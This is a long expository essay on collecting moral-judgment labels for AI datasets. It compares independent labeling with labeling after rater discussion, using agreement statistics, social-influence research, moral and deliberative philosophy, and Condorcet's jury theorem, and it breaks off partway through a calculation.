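# Discussion among raters versus independent labeling for moral judgments

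## How moral labels are made, alone or after discussion

A moral label is a recorded judgment that an act is right, wrong, or acceptable to some degree. The people who make these judgments are called raters or annotators. Some are crowd workers on a platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, and others are students or specialists trained by a research team. They read a short description of what somebody did and pick an answer from a fixed list. Researchers collect thousands of these answers into a dataset, which they use to train an AI system, test whether its judgments match people's, or study moral opinion.

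The question raters answer varies between studies. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) asked whether the narrator of a scenario clearly should not have done what he or she describes. Its dataset, ETHICS, has more than 130,000 examples, including about 21,000 on this kind of everyday morality. Raters for *MM-SCALE* (2026) saw an image of a social setting with three to five possible actions and scored each action from 1 (very unacceptable) to 5 (very acceptable).

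Some projects also reuse labels from earlier ones. Delphi, an early model for making moral judgments, was trained on 1.7 million judgments. According to *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), these all came from existing datasets, including ETHICS, and the Delphi team used the crowd workers' judgments unchanged. Any distortion in the original labels therefore entered Delphi's training data.

In an invented example, the ladder case, a woman wants to clear her gutter. Her neighbour is away for the weekend, so she takes the ladder from his unlocked shed, uses it for an hour and puts it back. He had lent it to her once in the spring and asked her to check with him before taking it again. Five raters judge whether it was wrong to take the ladder, under guidelines that count an act as wrong even when the wrong is small. Three answer "wrong" and two "not wrong". After they talk for ten minutes,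 all five answer "wrong".

### Three procedures

The simplest procedure is independent labeling with a majority vote. A research team writes guidelines and gives each case to several raters, who don't see each other's answers or reasons. The most common answer becomes the label. With a numerical scale, the team usually takes the average instead. The ladder case is labeled "wrong" by three votes to two. If the team publishes only the winning label, users of the dataset won't know that two raters disagreed.

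In *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023) reviewed 591 publications that introduced text datasets. Of the publications that had to combine raters' labels into one, 34% reported using a majority vote, 14% reported that a person settled the labels by hand, and 46% described the method unclearly or not at all. The datasets were not limited to moral judgments, but users of moral labels should expect similar gaps in reporting.

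Some teams require more than a bare majority. For the short everyday scenarios in ETHICS, Hendrycks and colleagues had five workers relabel each example and kept it only if at least four agreed. They wanted clear-cut cases and deliberately avoided dilemmas. Under their rule, the ladder case would be excluded at 3–2 and included at 5–0, so discussion before the count could change which cases a dataset contains as well as their labels.

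A majority vote makes sense if each case has one correct label and the majority is more likely than the minority to have found it. Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, point out this assumption and show how badly the majority label can represent the annotators. In one dataset of emotion labels, 27 of 82 annotators had very low agreement with the majority on whether a text expressed disgust. Some of the 27 may have been careless, but others may have had good reasons to read the texts differently. For this reason, perspectivists, whose work Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) survey in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, treat some disagreement as information to keep.

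Independent labeling with adjudication starts the same way. Matching labels are kept, and a third person or a lead rater decides the cases where labels differ. Prabhakaran and colleagues observe that this expert adjudicator is often one of the study's authors. In the ladder case, the adjudicator reads the text, perhaps with the raters' comments beside it, and enters "wrong" or "not wrong". None of the five raters has changed their mind, and the label now rests on one person's judgment in a case where people disagree.

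In the third procedure, deliberation, the raters exchange reasons before the final label. Usually they label alone first and then discuss only the cases they disagree on. Cao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *The Moral Foundations Weibo Corpus*, had three trained undergraduates sort posts from the Chinese platform Weibo into ten moral categories, such as care, cheating and betrayal, and one non-moral category. When the students disagreed about a post, they discussed it until they reached a consensus.

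After deliberating, the group may submit one joint label, as the Weibo raters did, or each rater may label the case again privately and the team counts those second answers. Private relabeling gives the team much more information. For example, if the five ladder raters announce a consensus but then split four to one in private, someone agreed aloud without being convinced.

Annotation projects often mix the procedures. In the first two stages of *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark for AI tutoring, two annotators discuss each disagreement live, and a senior researcher decides if they can't agree. In the third stage, three workers vote, and the senior researcher decides only when all three differ, which happened in 152 of 3,600 instances. For *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten people who had run or done annotation.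 They list the choice between consensus and independent labeling among the decisions that can affect the result. They found that teams treat many such decisions as defaults and leave them out of what they publish.

### What agreement statistics measure

Teams commonly judge the quality of their labels by how often raters agree. Raw agreement can mislead, because two people who answered at random would still match now and then. Cohen's kappa, a statistic for two raters, corrects for this. Suppose raters A and B each label 100 cases:

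| | B: wrong | B: not wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A: wrong** | 40 | 20 |
| **A: not wrong** | 10 | 30 |

They agree on 40 + 30 = 70 cases, so observed agreement is 0.70. A answers "wrong" 60% of the time and B 50%. If their answers had nothing to do with each other, both would say "wrong" in 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 of cases and both "not wrong" in 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, which makes an expected agreement of 0.50. Kappa is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the two actually reached:

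κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On one widely used scale, 0.40 counts as "fair" and 0.41 as "moderate", but Klie and colleagues warn that these boundaries are arbitrary and have no theoretical basis.

If A and B now discuss the 30 cases on which they differ and settle every one, observed agreement and kappa both rise to 1, but the labels may not be more accurate. Moral cases have no answer key, but suppose for the sake of the arithmetic that these do, and that A and B are both correct on 60 of the 70 cases where they agreed from the start and both wrong on the other 10. On each disputed case, exactly one of them is correct. Before the discussion, 120 + 30 = 150 of their 200 labels are correct, or 75%. If the correct side prevails in half of the disputes, accuracy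 is still 75% afterwards, although kappa has risen from 0.40 to 1. If the more forceful rater is usually wrong, and the correct side prevails in only 10 of the 30 disputes, accuracy falls to 70% while kappa still rises to 1.

Agreement statistics cannot reveal the ten shared mistakes, voting cannot correct them, and raters who discuss only their disagreements will never get to them. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (Thomas, Borchers and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from education. Annotators who take "student engagement" to mean raised hands may agree almost perfectly, but they will all overlook a quiet pupil who is following the lesson closely.

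Kappa drops when one label is very common, because chance alone then produces many matches. In an example from *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), two raters agree on 90 of 100 items, but their label frequencies would produce 82 matches by chance, so kappa is only about 0.44. If both raters use the same one label for every item, kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. Fleiss' kappa, which is used for larger groups, starts from the share of rater pairs who agree. Five raters form ten pairs. In the ladder case, four of the ten agree before the discussion (three pairs on "wrong", one on "not wrong") and all ten agree after it.

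The meaning of an agreement score therefore depends on whether a team measures it before or after discussion. For *The Moralization Corpus* (2025), a collection of texts that use moral values to press a demand, two annotators decided separately whether each passage belonged. Their kappa of 0.71 reflects how similarly they read the passages on their own. A kappa calculated after discussion mostly reflects how much of the disagreement the discussion resolved. Cao and colleagues warn in their coding guide for the Weibo posts that too much resolution through discussion can artificially inflate reliability.

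Some projects nevertheless accept labels only when annotators agree enough. For *PsyGUARD* (2024), a system that assesses suicide risk in counseling texts, the team sent any batch with a Fleiss' kappa below 0.6 back to the annotators for revision until it passed. Having a batch rejected gives annotators a reason to agree that is unrelated to the texts. Thomas and colleagues object to a similar practice, in which researchers report discussing disagreements until kappa reached a threshold but don't explain how they resolved them.

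### Two kinds of influence

The usual terms for why people change an answer after hearing from others come from *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955). Informational influence occurs when someone accepts what others provide as evidence about reality. That evidence may be a fact, an argument, or just the knowledge that three other people answered differently. Normative influence occurs when someone conforms to what others expect, for instance to fit in or to end a conflict. Deutsch and Gerard note that the two commonly occur together, and that people can say things they do not believe.

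Their experiment had 101 students match the length of a line while the other participants appeared to give unanimous wrong answers on two-thirds of the trials. These answers came from confederates or from signal lights that the experimenters controlled. Students who sat face to face with the confederates went along with the error about 7.1 times on average. Those who sat behind partitions and answered by pressing a button did so 5.9 times. The average rose to 12.5 when the experimenters kept the partitions but told the students that they formed a group and that the most accurate groups would win theatre tickets. Seven of the fifteen students in that condition mentioned, unprompted, a sense of obligation to the others.

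Students made far fewer such errors when they wrote down their own judgment before seeing the others'. Among students behind partitions, those who wrote nothing first made about 5.9 errors, those who wrote on an erasable pad that only they would see made 3.9, and those who wrote on paper made about 1.4.

The experiment is a poor model of the ladder case in one respect, because anyone can measure the length of a line. But it may understate how much other people influence moral raters. The students yielded somewhat more often when they judged the lines from memory. Deutsch and Gerard had predicted this, reasoning that people who are less sure of their own judgment are more open to both kinds of influence.

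### From 3–2 to 5–0

At least four things could have happened in those ten minutes to the two raters who initially said that taking the ladder was not wrong.

Both raters may have missed a fact. For example, they may have skimmed the last sentence of the story and not noticed that the neighbour had asked the woman to check with him first. When someone reads that sentence aloud, the raters correct their mistake.

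They may have misread the instruction, taking "wrong" to mean seriously wrong, something one would confront a neighbour over, although the guidelines count small wrongs too. Correcting that would change their label but not their view of the woman's conduct. Had this point been left open, the guidelines themselves would need improving. Harvey and colleagues make the general point that an annotator who does not follow the instructions needs feedback or training, while instructions that do not settle the answer need rewriting, and that a team looking only at the disagreement can easily choose the wrong remedy.

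A rater may change their label because they heard a persuasive reason. For example, a rater might know every fact and understand the task, but think that using an idle ladder for an hour hurt nobody. Another rater replies that the neighbour had said how he wanted his things treated, and that his request still applies when he isn't home to enforce it. The first rater hadn't considered this, and now thinks the act was wrong.

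The two raters may instead have given way while still thinking the act was harmless and fine, because they were outnumbered three to two, the group had forty more cases to get through, and one of the three was very sure of himself. This is normative influence, whereas the first three explanations are informational. In a borderline version, a rater hears no real argument but decides that three people are more likely to be right than two. That counts as informational influence, since the rater treats the votes as evidence, but it adds no new consideration about the ladder.

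The two raters may also have changed their labels for different reasons. One may have missed the sentence about the spring at first, while the other got tired of arguing. In each case, the dataset has the same five labels and agreement statistics, so nobody can tell from the final labels alone whether the group noticed something or wore two of its members down. This leaves open whether discussion makes moral labels better or only more uniform.

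## What would make a moral label better and not only more agreed

Researchers collect moral labels for different purposes, and a discussion that serves one purpose can defeat another.

Some teams use raters to find the correct moral answer. They assume that taking the ladder either was or was not wrong, whatever the five raters think. Discussion can help because five people usually think of more considerations than one, and a rater who noticed the neighbour's request can point it out to one who didn't. Discussion can also replace correct labels with wrong ones if the three raters in the majority are mistaken and persuasive. Nobody can look up the correct answer afterwards to check which happened.

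A team may instead want considered judgments, meaning what each rater thinks when they know the relevant facts, have attended to the opposing reasons and are under no pressure. Discussion can supply facts and reasons that a rater working alone and in a hurry would miss, but it can also create pressure. Two raters can reach opposite considered judgments without either label being defective, because each label records what one person thinks. Suppose two raters both label an act "wrong" without much thought, and one of them changes her mind after they talk. Both labels may now be better, even though the raters no longer agree.

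Other researchers want to know how opinion is distributed in a population, for example what share of adults think it is wrong to borrow a ladder without asking. For them, the best label is what a person would say without having discussed the case. Once raters have discussed it, their answers no longer represent the population's, because hardly anyone else has had that discussion.

The distortion can be large even if nobody argues badly. Suppose that 80% of a population would answer "wrong", that a team draws groups of five at random, and that every group settles on the view of its initial majority. The chance that at least three of the five start with "wrong" is

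10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.94

so the team would report that about 94% of people think the act wrong. If the true figure were 60%, the same procedure would give about 68%.

Brief discussion could still help this team by correcting raters who misread the story, but clearer wording or a comprehension question would do that without exposing anyone to other people's views. Independent labeling also doesn't guarantee a good sample. Fleisig and colleagues point out that American workers on Mechanical Turk are disproportionately white and young. Teams often set no limit on how much one person may label, so a dataset can mainly record the opinions of its busiest workers.

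### Can one rater prove the answer to another?

Discussion is more likely to lead people to a correct answer when someone who has it can show the others that it is correct. The psychologist Patrick Laughlin arranged group tasks along a scale on this basis. Intellective tasks, such as a simple algebra problem, are at one end because one member can demonstrate the right answer to the rest. Judgmental tasks, such as choosing the best painting in a show, are at the other end because they have no demonstrably correct answer.

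Laughlin and Ellis later set out four conditions for a demonstration to succeed. The group must share a system of ideas in which the problem can be solved, and have enough information to solve it. Members who can't find the answer must know enough to recognise it when they hear it. Those who can find it need the ability, motivation and time to explain it.

On tasks that meet these conditions, one or two members with the right answer can often persuade the others. On judgmental tasks, groups tend to adopt the view that most members held at the start. Maier (1967), in *Assets and Liabilities in Group Problem Solving*, warned that even problem-solving groups can confuse reaching agreement with finding the right answer, and that a minority with the correct solution may have little influence.

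A moral case usually combines both kinds of task. Whether the neighbour asked the woman to check with him first is a factual question that anyone can settle by rereading the story. Whether "wrong" covers small wrongs is a question of interpretation. It is close to intellective if the guidelines are clear on this point, as they are in the ladder case, and judgmental if they are vague. The evaluative question is whether his request still counts when ignoring it does him no harm.

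There is a good argument for calling that last question judgmental. One rater may think that only the effects of an act matter, and another that an owner's wishes about his things matter regardless of the effects. Each can follow the other's reasoning and still reject the conclusion. They lack the shared system of ideas that Laughlin and Ellis required, and they won't get it by rereading the story.

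Raters can, however, demonstrate more about evaluative questions than this suggests. Laughlin noticed that evidence can show some scientific hypotheses to be false but often leaves several that fit equally well. Moral argument can work similarly. Suppose a rater excuses the woman because nobody was hurt, but condemns a man who secretly reads his sister's diary and is never found out. Others can show her that she needs to find a relevant difference between the cases or give up one of her judgments, though they can't show her which one. Many cases are easier than this. Hendrycks and colleagues selected clear-cut scenarios for ETHICS, which are cases where most raters' moral outlooks overlap.

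A judgmental question can still have a true answer, since a claim can be true even if nobody can prove it to a doubter. Someone who believes in moral truth can therefore accept that groups will handle the evaluative part of a case much as they handle a choice between paintings.

In practice, questions of fact and value are hard to separate. Fleisig and colleagues describe an experiment in which annotators judged either whether an outfit matched a description or whether it broke a dress code based on the same description. They were less likely to find a violation than the features that would constitute one. Fleisig and colleagues take this to mean that annotators consider the consequences of their answer, such as someone being punished. A dispute that sounds factual may therefore be partly about what ought to happen to the person in the story. Teams that let raters discuss would benefit from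 recording what each dispute was about, because agreement on a fact in the text is much better evidence of improvement than agreement on how much a request matters.

### Arguments for discussion

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) makes the best-known argument for hearing objections. Mill held that a person who cannot answer the reasons on the other side has no ground for preferring his own opinion. Mill thought he should hear those reasons from people who believe them, because they will argue most persuasively. The opposing view may be true or partly true. Even if it is false, contesting it keeps the true view from becoming a prejudice that people repeat without understanding.

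By Mill's standard, a list of pros and cons in the annotation guidelines is a poor substitute for a rater who thinks that taking the ladder was fine. But a group may not include such a rater. Manin argues that supporters of deliberation should encourage opposing views where none appear, and points to the courts, where a judge must hear both parties before deciding. Neither argument requires the listeners to agree, so a rater could understand the best objection and still keep her label.

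John Rawls, in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), described when a moral judgment deserves trust. Competent judges need only normal intelligence, but they must know the facts, look for reasons on both sides, allow for their own prejudices and be able to imagine what is at stake for everyone involved. Their judgment counts as considered only if they feel certain of it and have nothing to fear or gain from the verdict. Someone must first have investigated the facts carefully, and everyone concerned must have had a fair chance to state their side. Competent judges must also decide similar cases the same way at other times and places.

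Rawls also excluded hypothetical cases and judgments reached by consciously applying an ethical principle. He wanted to use considered judgments to test principles, and the test would be circular if the principles had produced the judgments.

Few moral labels would pass this test. Most of the cases are invented, raters may be working from a written rule about what counts as wrong, and nobody hears from the neighbour. Raters also have something to lose if a team sends back batches with low agreement, as the PsyGUARD team did with its counseling texts. Discussion could help in part, since one rater can speak up for the neighbour, but it could also make raters fear how the group will react if they give the wrong verdict.

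In Rawls's procedure, discussion is mainly a way to test principles. Competent judges openly criticise a proposed principle, then each reflects on it and compares it with their own considered judgments. Rawls hoped that the judges would gradually come to agree on some principles without coercion. Their agreement would be worth something because each of them was free to withhold it.

R. M. Hare and Peter Singer accused Rawls of making ethics subjective. O'Neil replied in *On Rawls' Justification Procedure* that Rawls relies on judgments on which competent judges agree, and that objectivity in ethics, as in science, requires only a rational procedure for justifying principles. O'Neil thought some appeal to moral consensus was inescapable. If so, agreement among raters can be evidence, but its strength depends on the raters' competence and how they came to agree.

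Jürgen Habermas gave conversation a larger role. Estlund explains in *Democracy and the Real Speech Situation* that Habermas understood descriptive truth as whatever could survive an idealized form of communication, and had a related but separate ideal for practical questions. *Patriotic Not Deliberative* sorts his rules for discussion into three groups. Under the first, speakers should avoid contradicting themselves and use their words consistently. Under the second, they should defend only what they really believe, and give a reason if they dispute something that is not under discussion. Under the third, nobody who is competent to speak may be shut out, and everyone may ask questions. This last group is meant to ensure that people change their minds only because of the better argument.

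A ten-minute chat between crowd workers who are paid by the task is very different from an ideal discussion. The workers' consensus is evidence of what an ideal discussion would have produced only to the extent that their chat resembled one.

### Whose reasons get a hearing

Rules that let everyone speak do not guarantee that everyone will be listened to. In *Against Deliberation* (1997), which Levine quotes at length, the political scientist Lynn Sanders argued that some people may be ignored no matter how good their reasons are or how well they express them. Better rules for argument won't help them, because "one cannot counter a pernicious group dynamic with a good reason".

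Iris Marion Young made a similar case in an essay from the 1990s, translated into Spanish as *La democracia y "el otro"* (Young, 2015). She argued that the usual norms of deliberation reward assertive, orderly, general and calm speech, and that socially privileged people tend to speak this way. People who speak hesitantly, or with anger or pain, lose credibility for reasons unrelated to their claims. Young cites jury studies, reported in an earlier version of Sanders's paper, in which men talked considerably more than women and more often took the lead.

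Young also disagreed with Habermas about what it means to lose an argument. She quotes him describing argument as a contest that participants want to win, but whose structure directs their competition towards finding the truth. Young replied that someone who gives in to "the better argument" may only have run out of counterarguments. In a discussion, a rater who can't explain on the spot why she thinks borrowing the ladder was harmless might drop a defensible judgment.

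Chambers (2007), in *Public Reason that Speaks to People*, credits Young with distinguishing external exclusion, which keeps people out of a discussion, from internal exclusion, which lets them in but gives what they say less weight because of how they say it. A team can recruit a varied group of raters and still lose most of that variety to internal exclusion once the raters start talking, and the team won't notice if it looks only at who took part.

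Levine takes these worries seriously but points out that privileged people also like to avoid giving reasons. An autocrat can say "because I said so", and ordinary people have long demanded a better justification. He accepts, however, that advantaged people may prevail in formal bodies such as American juries. Groups of raters look more like juries than like crowds confronting an autocrat, so his reply only partly answers the worries about them.

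None of this is an argument for silent voting. Scudder (2015) places both Young and Sanders in a distinct group of critics who object to the means of deliberation, especially a narrow idea of rational argument. Young wanted discussion to include greeting, rhetoric and storytelling as well as argument. In *Social Difference as a Political Resource*, a chapter of her 2000 book *Inclusion and Democracy*, she argued that people in different social positions know different things about how society works, and that sharing this knowledge can correct the bias of a dominant group.

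Independent labeling gives a quiet rater's vote the same weight as a loud one's. But if one of five raters knows something that the other four don't, they will outvote her without learning it. Asking every rater to write down a reason before the group talks would preserve her contribution, though it would still favour people who write easily.

### Is disagreement itself a reason to change one's mind?

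Suppose a rater hears no reasons and learns only that another person, equally careful and well informed, gave the opposite answer. Philosophers call such a person an epistemic peer. In an example from David Christensen, two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic work out each diner's share of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other $45. Before anyone checks, it seems both should become much less confident.

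Suppose two raters answer a yes-or-no question, both answers are equally likely to be correct at the outset, and each rater is independently right 80% of the time. The chance that the first is right and the second wrong is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and the chance of the reverse is also 0.16. So once they know they disagree, each has a 50% chance of being right.

Now take five such raters who split three to two. The odds that the majority is right are 0.8³ × 0.2² to 0.8² × 0.2³, or 4 to 1. This 80% chance is the same as for one rater answering alone, because the two minority votes cancel two of the three majority votes. An outnumbered rater therefore has some reason to switch, but much less than they might assume from hearing that the majority disagrees.

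Not all philosophers accept that peers should split the difference. Thomas Kelly argues that the original evidence still matters, so if one person reasoned well from it and the other badly, they need not move equally far. It is also unclear how raters could identify their moral peers, since they have no answer key from which to compile a track record like the diners' record of past sums. Adam Elga points out that people who disagree about a serious moral question usually disagree about many connected questions too, and so may not regard each other as equally reliable.

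That reply is dangerous because it lets people dismiss anyone who disagrees with them often enough. Rawls avoided this problem by defining competent judges by their knowledge, reasonableness and sympathy, not their conclusions. He also thought it unreasonable to be confident in a judgment when competent judges disagree about it.

A rater who switches to "wrong" because three others said so may be weighing the evidence sensibly, but her new label can still make the dataset worse. A team that counts it has counted the other raters' votes twice. A team studying public opinion would want her own view anyway. If the form has a field for confidence, she could keep her original label and report lower confidence.

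### Keeping the disagreement

Perspectivists question whether a team should try to settle such disagreements at all. Fleisig and colleagues note that a rater whose labels are far from the average may belong to the community a text is about and understand it better than other raters do.

*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent statement of this position. It reviews 346 papers on annotation published between 2020 and 2025 and argues that teams manufacture "ground truth" through their choices about whom to recruit, how to word a task and how to combine the answers. Its examples include annotators who are more likely to flag hate speech when it targets their own racial group, and men's ratings of street safety that miss risks women experience.

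The review also describes pressure on raters who never meet one another. Poorly paid workers may give the answer they expect the client to want, to avoid a financial penalty, and workers who check labels suggested by a machine tend to confirm them. Independent labels can therefore suffer from normative influence too, and a fair comparison with discussion shouldn't treat them as purely private opinions. However, the review covers many kinds of annotation and does not measure how much these pressures distort moral labels.

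Munir and colleagues themselves used discussion to reach consensus when they disagreed about which papers to include at the title-and-abstract stage. This is less inconsistent than it sounds, because they had written inclusion criteria and mostly had to decide whether a paper met them, whereas raters of the ladder case may disagree about what the criteria should be.

The main practical objection to perspectivism is that keeping every disagreement in a dataset also means keeping every mistake. Fleisig and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the approach, say that its use will remain limited until teams have other ways to check quality. One option is to include control cases on which no reasonable person could disagree. For moral labels, the team would then have to decide which moral views are reasonable, and perspectivists distrust that kind of decision when a majority makes it.

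Sorting raters by demographic group is of limited help. In the research that Fleisig and colleagues survey, people's use of social media and their opinions about toxic content greatly helped predict disagreement about hate speech. Race also helped, but gender and education did not. Most perspectivist papers still test their systems against averaged labels, partly because a system usually has to produce one answer.

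Perspectivists also face a moral objection. If a fifth of raters see nothing wrong with a cruel act, it doesn't follow that an AI system should treat the act as one-fifth acceptable. Perspectivists can reply that keeping the individual labels doesn't commit anyone to that conclusion. It lets later users decide what to do about the minority, whereas keeping only the majority labels settles the question for them. Either way, I think somebody has to decide which disagreements a system should respect.

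Keeping all the verdicts may still not be enough. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) collected new labels and reasons from people and AI models for 500 cases from ETHICS. Three human annotators judged each case. Their verdicts agreed 88% of the time, and three leading models of 2025 matched the human majority about as often.

Their reasons matched much less. For everyday cases they had judged morally wrong, annotators chose one or more of ten moral principles, such as harm, justice or keeping promises. Machidon and colleagues measured overlap by dividing the number of principles that two annotators both chose by the number that either chose. If one picks harm and respect, and the other picks respect and promises, the overlap is 1/3. Average overlap was 0.42 between two people and 0.35 between a person and a model. For cases about whether an excuse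 releases someone from a duty, the averages were 0.27 and 0.24.

People and models often reached the same verdict for different reasons, but so did people among themselves. The annotation form may explain some of the mismatch, since an annotator who ticks one principle can't fully match one who ticks three. A stated reason also may not be what produced the verdict, as Machidon and colleagues say of the models.

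Raters who agree on a label for different reasons may disagree when the case changes. Suppose one rater condemns the woman because she ignored her neighbour's request, and another because she might have broken his ladder. They would disagree if the ladder were replaced with an iron bar that nobody could damage. The team would learn something from a discussion that revealed this difference, even if no label changed.

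### Signs of improvement without an answer key

A team can't check moral labels against an answer key, but it can look for changes that would be more likely if discussion had improved the raters' judgment than if it had only made them agree more.

The easiest improvement to check is whether raters corrected factual errors, because the text of the case shows who was right. Rawls similarly hoped that people who gave up a moral conviction could trace it to a mistaken belief or a narrow bias. But groups may check facts selectively. If a majority corrects every error the minority makes and overlooks its own, the group will make many genuine corrections, but the result will be skewed in the majority's favor. The team should therefore also check the facts everyone agreed on.

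Having raters label again in private after discussion can reveal which ones only went along with the group, but a change that lasts in private is harder to interpret. A rater who switched to "wrong" during discussion and keeps that label in private may have been persuaded by a good reason or a bad one, may have taken the others' votes as evidence, or may want to be consistent with what she said aloud.

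Agreement between separate groups is also encouraging, and it resembles the stability that Rawls required, but it can increase without anyone's judgment improving. In the earlier example, 80% of the population would answer "wrong" and every group of five adopts its initial majority's view. Two randomly chosen people give the same answer 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but two groups do so about 89% of the time (0.94² + 0.06²). The groups look more reliable although nobody has learned anything. Agreement would be far more informative if the groups had begun with opposite majorities. Even then, they might share a prejudice, or the same kind of confident person might have dominated each group.

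Raters who have understood a reason should be able to use it in a new case. After discussing the ladder, each rater could privately judge two women who borrow bicycles. The first takes one without checking, though its owner had asked her to check first. The second takes one from a neighbour who had told her to use it whenever she liked. A rater who grasped the point about the request should distinguish between the cases, while one who learned only that this group likes the answer "wrong" may condemn both women. The test can still mislead, because raters can apply a bad principle consistently, or apply a good one where something else matters more.

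Finally, a team can ask raters to state the other side's reasons, as Mill would have wanted, and have people who hold that view judge whether the summary is fair. A rater who keeps her label but can now explain why others reject it has gained an understanding that no agreement statistic would show. Yet a fluent person can recite an argument without giving it any weight. The test also favours articulate people, the bias Young and Sanders complained of. A rater may understand why an act would hurt someone but be unable to explain it in a way that a research team would score highly.

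## Why combining judgments depends on independent errors

A team that collects five labels for each case and keeps the most common one hopes that the raters' mistakes will cancel out. If one rater skims the ladder story and another misreads the guidelines, the vote still comes out right as long as the other three don't make the same kind of mistake. Discussion can undermine this by spreading mistakes from one rater to another, but it can also correct mistakes before anyone votes. If each case has a correct answer, we can use probability theory to calculate how much discussion must improve the raters' judgment to make up for the lost independence.

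### The jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet published the basic result in 1785. A group votes between two answers, one of them correct, and the majority decides. Every voter has the same probability of choosing the correct answer, and that probability is above 1/2. The voters' errors are independent, so learning that one voter is wrong doesn't change the chance that another is. Under these assumptions, a larger group is more likely to be right (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties), and its chance of being right approaches certainty as it grows.

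Take three raters who are each right 70% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. The same calculation for other groups gives:

| Number of raters | Majority right if each is right 70% of the time | Majority right if each is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
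| 1 | 70.0% | 40.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 35.2% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 31.7% |
| 15 | 95.0% | 21.3% |

The last column shows that, by the same theorem, adding raters makes the vote less accurate when raters are more often wrong than right. This could easily happen in some moral cases, for example if most raters share a prejudice about the people involved.

Without an answer key, a team can't tell whether its raters are right more or less than half the time. Five raters who are each right 60% of the time will be unanimous in 0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵ ≈ 8.8% of cases, and so will five raters who are each right 40% of the time. Splits of four to one and three to two are also equally common in the two groups, so their agreement statistics would look the same, even though the majority is right 68% of the time in the first group and 32% in the second.

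Majority voting exaggerates whichever way the raters lean. In the earlier example, groups of five made an opinion held by 80% of people appear to be held by 94%. This exaggeration is a fault in a survey, but a team looking for a correct answer relies on it.

### Errors that raters share without meeting

Raters who work alone don't necessarily make independent errors. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2021) call it a tempting mistake to think that votes are statistically independent whenever they don't influence one another. A secret ballot stops one vote from affecting the next, but anything that affects several voters at once will still make them right or wrong together. Their examples include shared evidence, a shared language or set of concepts, and noise or heat in the room.

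In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List apply this to courts. Condorcet's model would require each juror to have independent evidence about whether the defendant is guilty. Real jurors all see the same evidence, so misleading evidence will tend to mislead them all.

Raters are in the same position, since everyone who labels the ladder case reads the same few sentences. If the sentence about the neighbour's request is easy to overlook, many raters will overlook it. Guidelines that don't explain whether small wrongs count will confuse raters wherever they live. Raters who grew up where neighbours borrow tools freely may all underrate the request, even if they have never met.

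Suppose that five cases out of six are clear and each rater gets them right 80% of the time, while the sixth is misleading and each rater gets it right only 20% of the time. Each rater is then right 70% of the time overall. If the raters' errors were independent across all cases, a majority of five would be right in about 83.7% of cases and a majority of fifteen in about 95%. Because they tend to err on the same cases, the figures are about 79.5% and 83%. The majority can never be right in more than five cases out of six, however many raters the team hires, because a very large group gets almost every clear case right and almost every misleading case wrong. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe a theorem with the same implication, that as a group grows without limit, its judgment is only as good as the facts it has to work with.

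The example also illustrates what they call a fundamental tension between Condorcet's two main assumptions, competence and independence. Across all six cases, the raters are competent but their errors are correlated. If we consider only the misleading cases, the errors are independent, but the raters are no longer competent. A team can usually defend either assumption, but rarely both for the same set of cases.

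For numerical labels, a short formula gives the cost of shared errors. Suppose n raters score an act on a scale. Each score equals the correct score plus an error, and the errors average zero over many cases and have variance σ². Any two raters' errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of n errors consists of n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². The average is the sum divided by n, so its variance is the variance of the sum divided by n²:

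variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and the variance is σ²/n. The effective number of raters is the number of independent raters whose average would be equally reliable. Setting σ² divided by this number equal to the variance above gives

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

If the correlation between raters' errors is ρ = 0.5, five raters count as 5/3, or about 1.7 independent ones. A hundred count as 1.98, and the limit is 1/ρ = 2, however many raters are added. With a correlation of 0.1, five raters count as 3.6. A team with five highly correlated raters would therefore gain more from finding five less similar ones than from adding a thousand of the same kind.

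Each rater's error has a shared part and a private part. Averaging cancels the private parts but leaves the shared part. The formula also slightly understates the error that remains, because it assumes that errors average zero. If all raters are slightly too lenient in every case, the average will be too lenient by the same amount, and the variance won't reflect it.

Independence also matters for majority votes. In the 1990s, Ladha studied voting with correlations between pairs of voters, and Dietrich and Spiekermann cite this work among results showing that more independence leads to better majority decisions. When errors are less correlated, some raters are more likely to be right when others are wrong.

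### When discussion is worth the lost independence

Discussion makes raters' judgments more alike, but it also lets them pool what each has noticed. Dietrich and Spiekermann conjecture that this usually makes people more competent, though they accept that discussion can also spread misleading evidence or lead people to follow a bad opinion leader. They add that people who already know the same things and reason in the same way gain little from talking.

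Suppose a team has fifteen raters who are each right 70% of the time and make independent errors. If they work alone, the majority label is right 95% of the time. The team could instead divide them into five groups of three, have each group discuss the case and submit one label, and take the majority of the five labels.

If each group simply adopts the view that most of its members started with, it will be right 78.4% of the time, and the majority of the five groups will be right 92.9% of the time. This is slightly worse than fifteen separate votes, because the team no longer knows whether a group was unanimous or split two to one. To match the lone raters, each group has to be right about 81% of the time:

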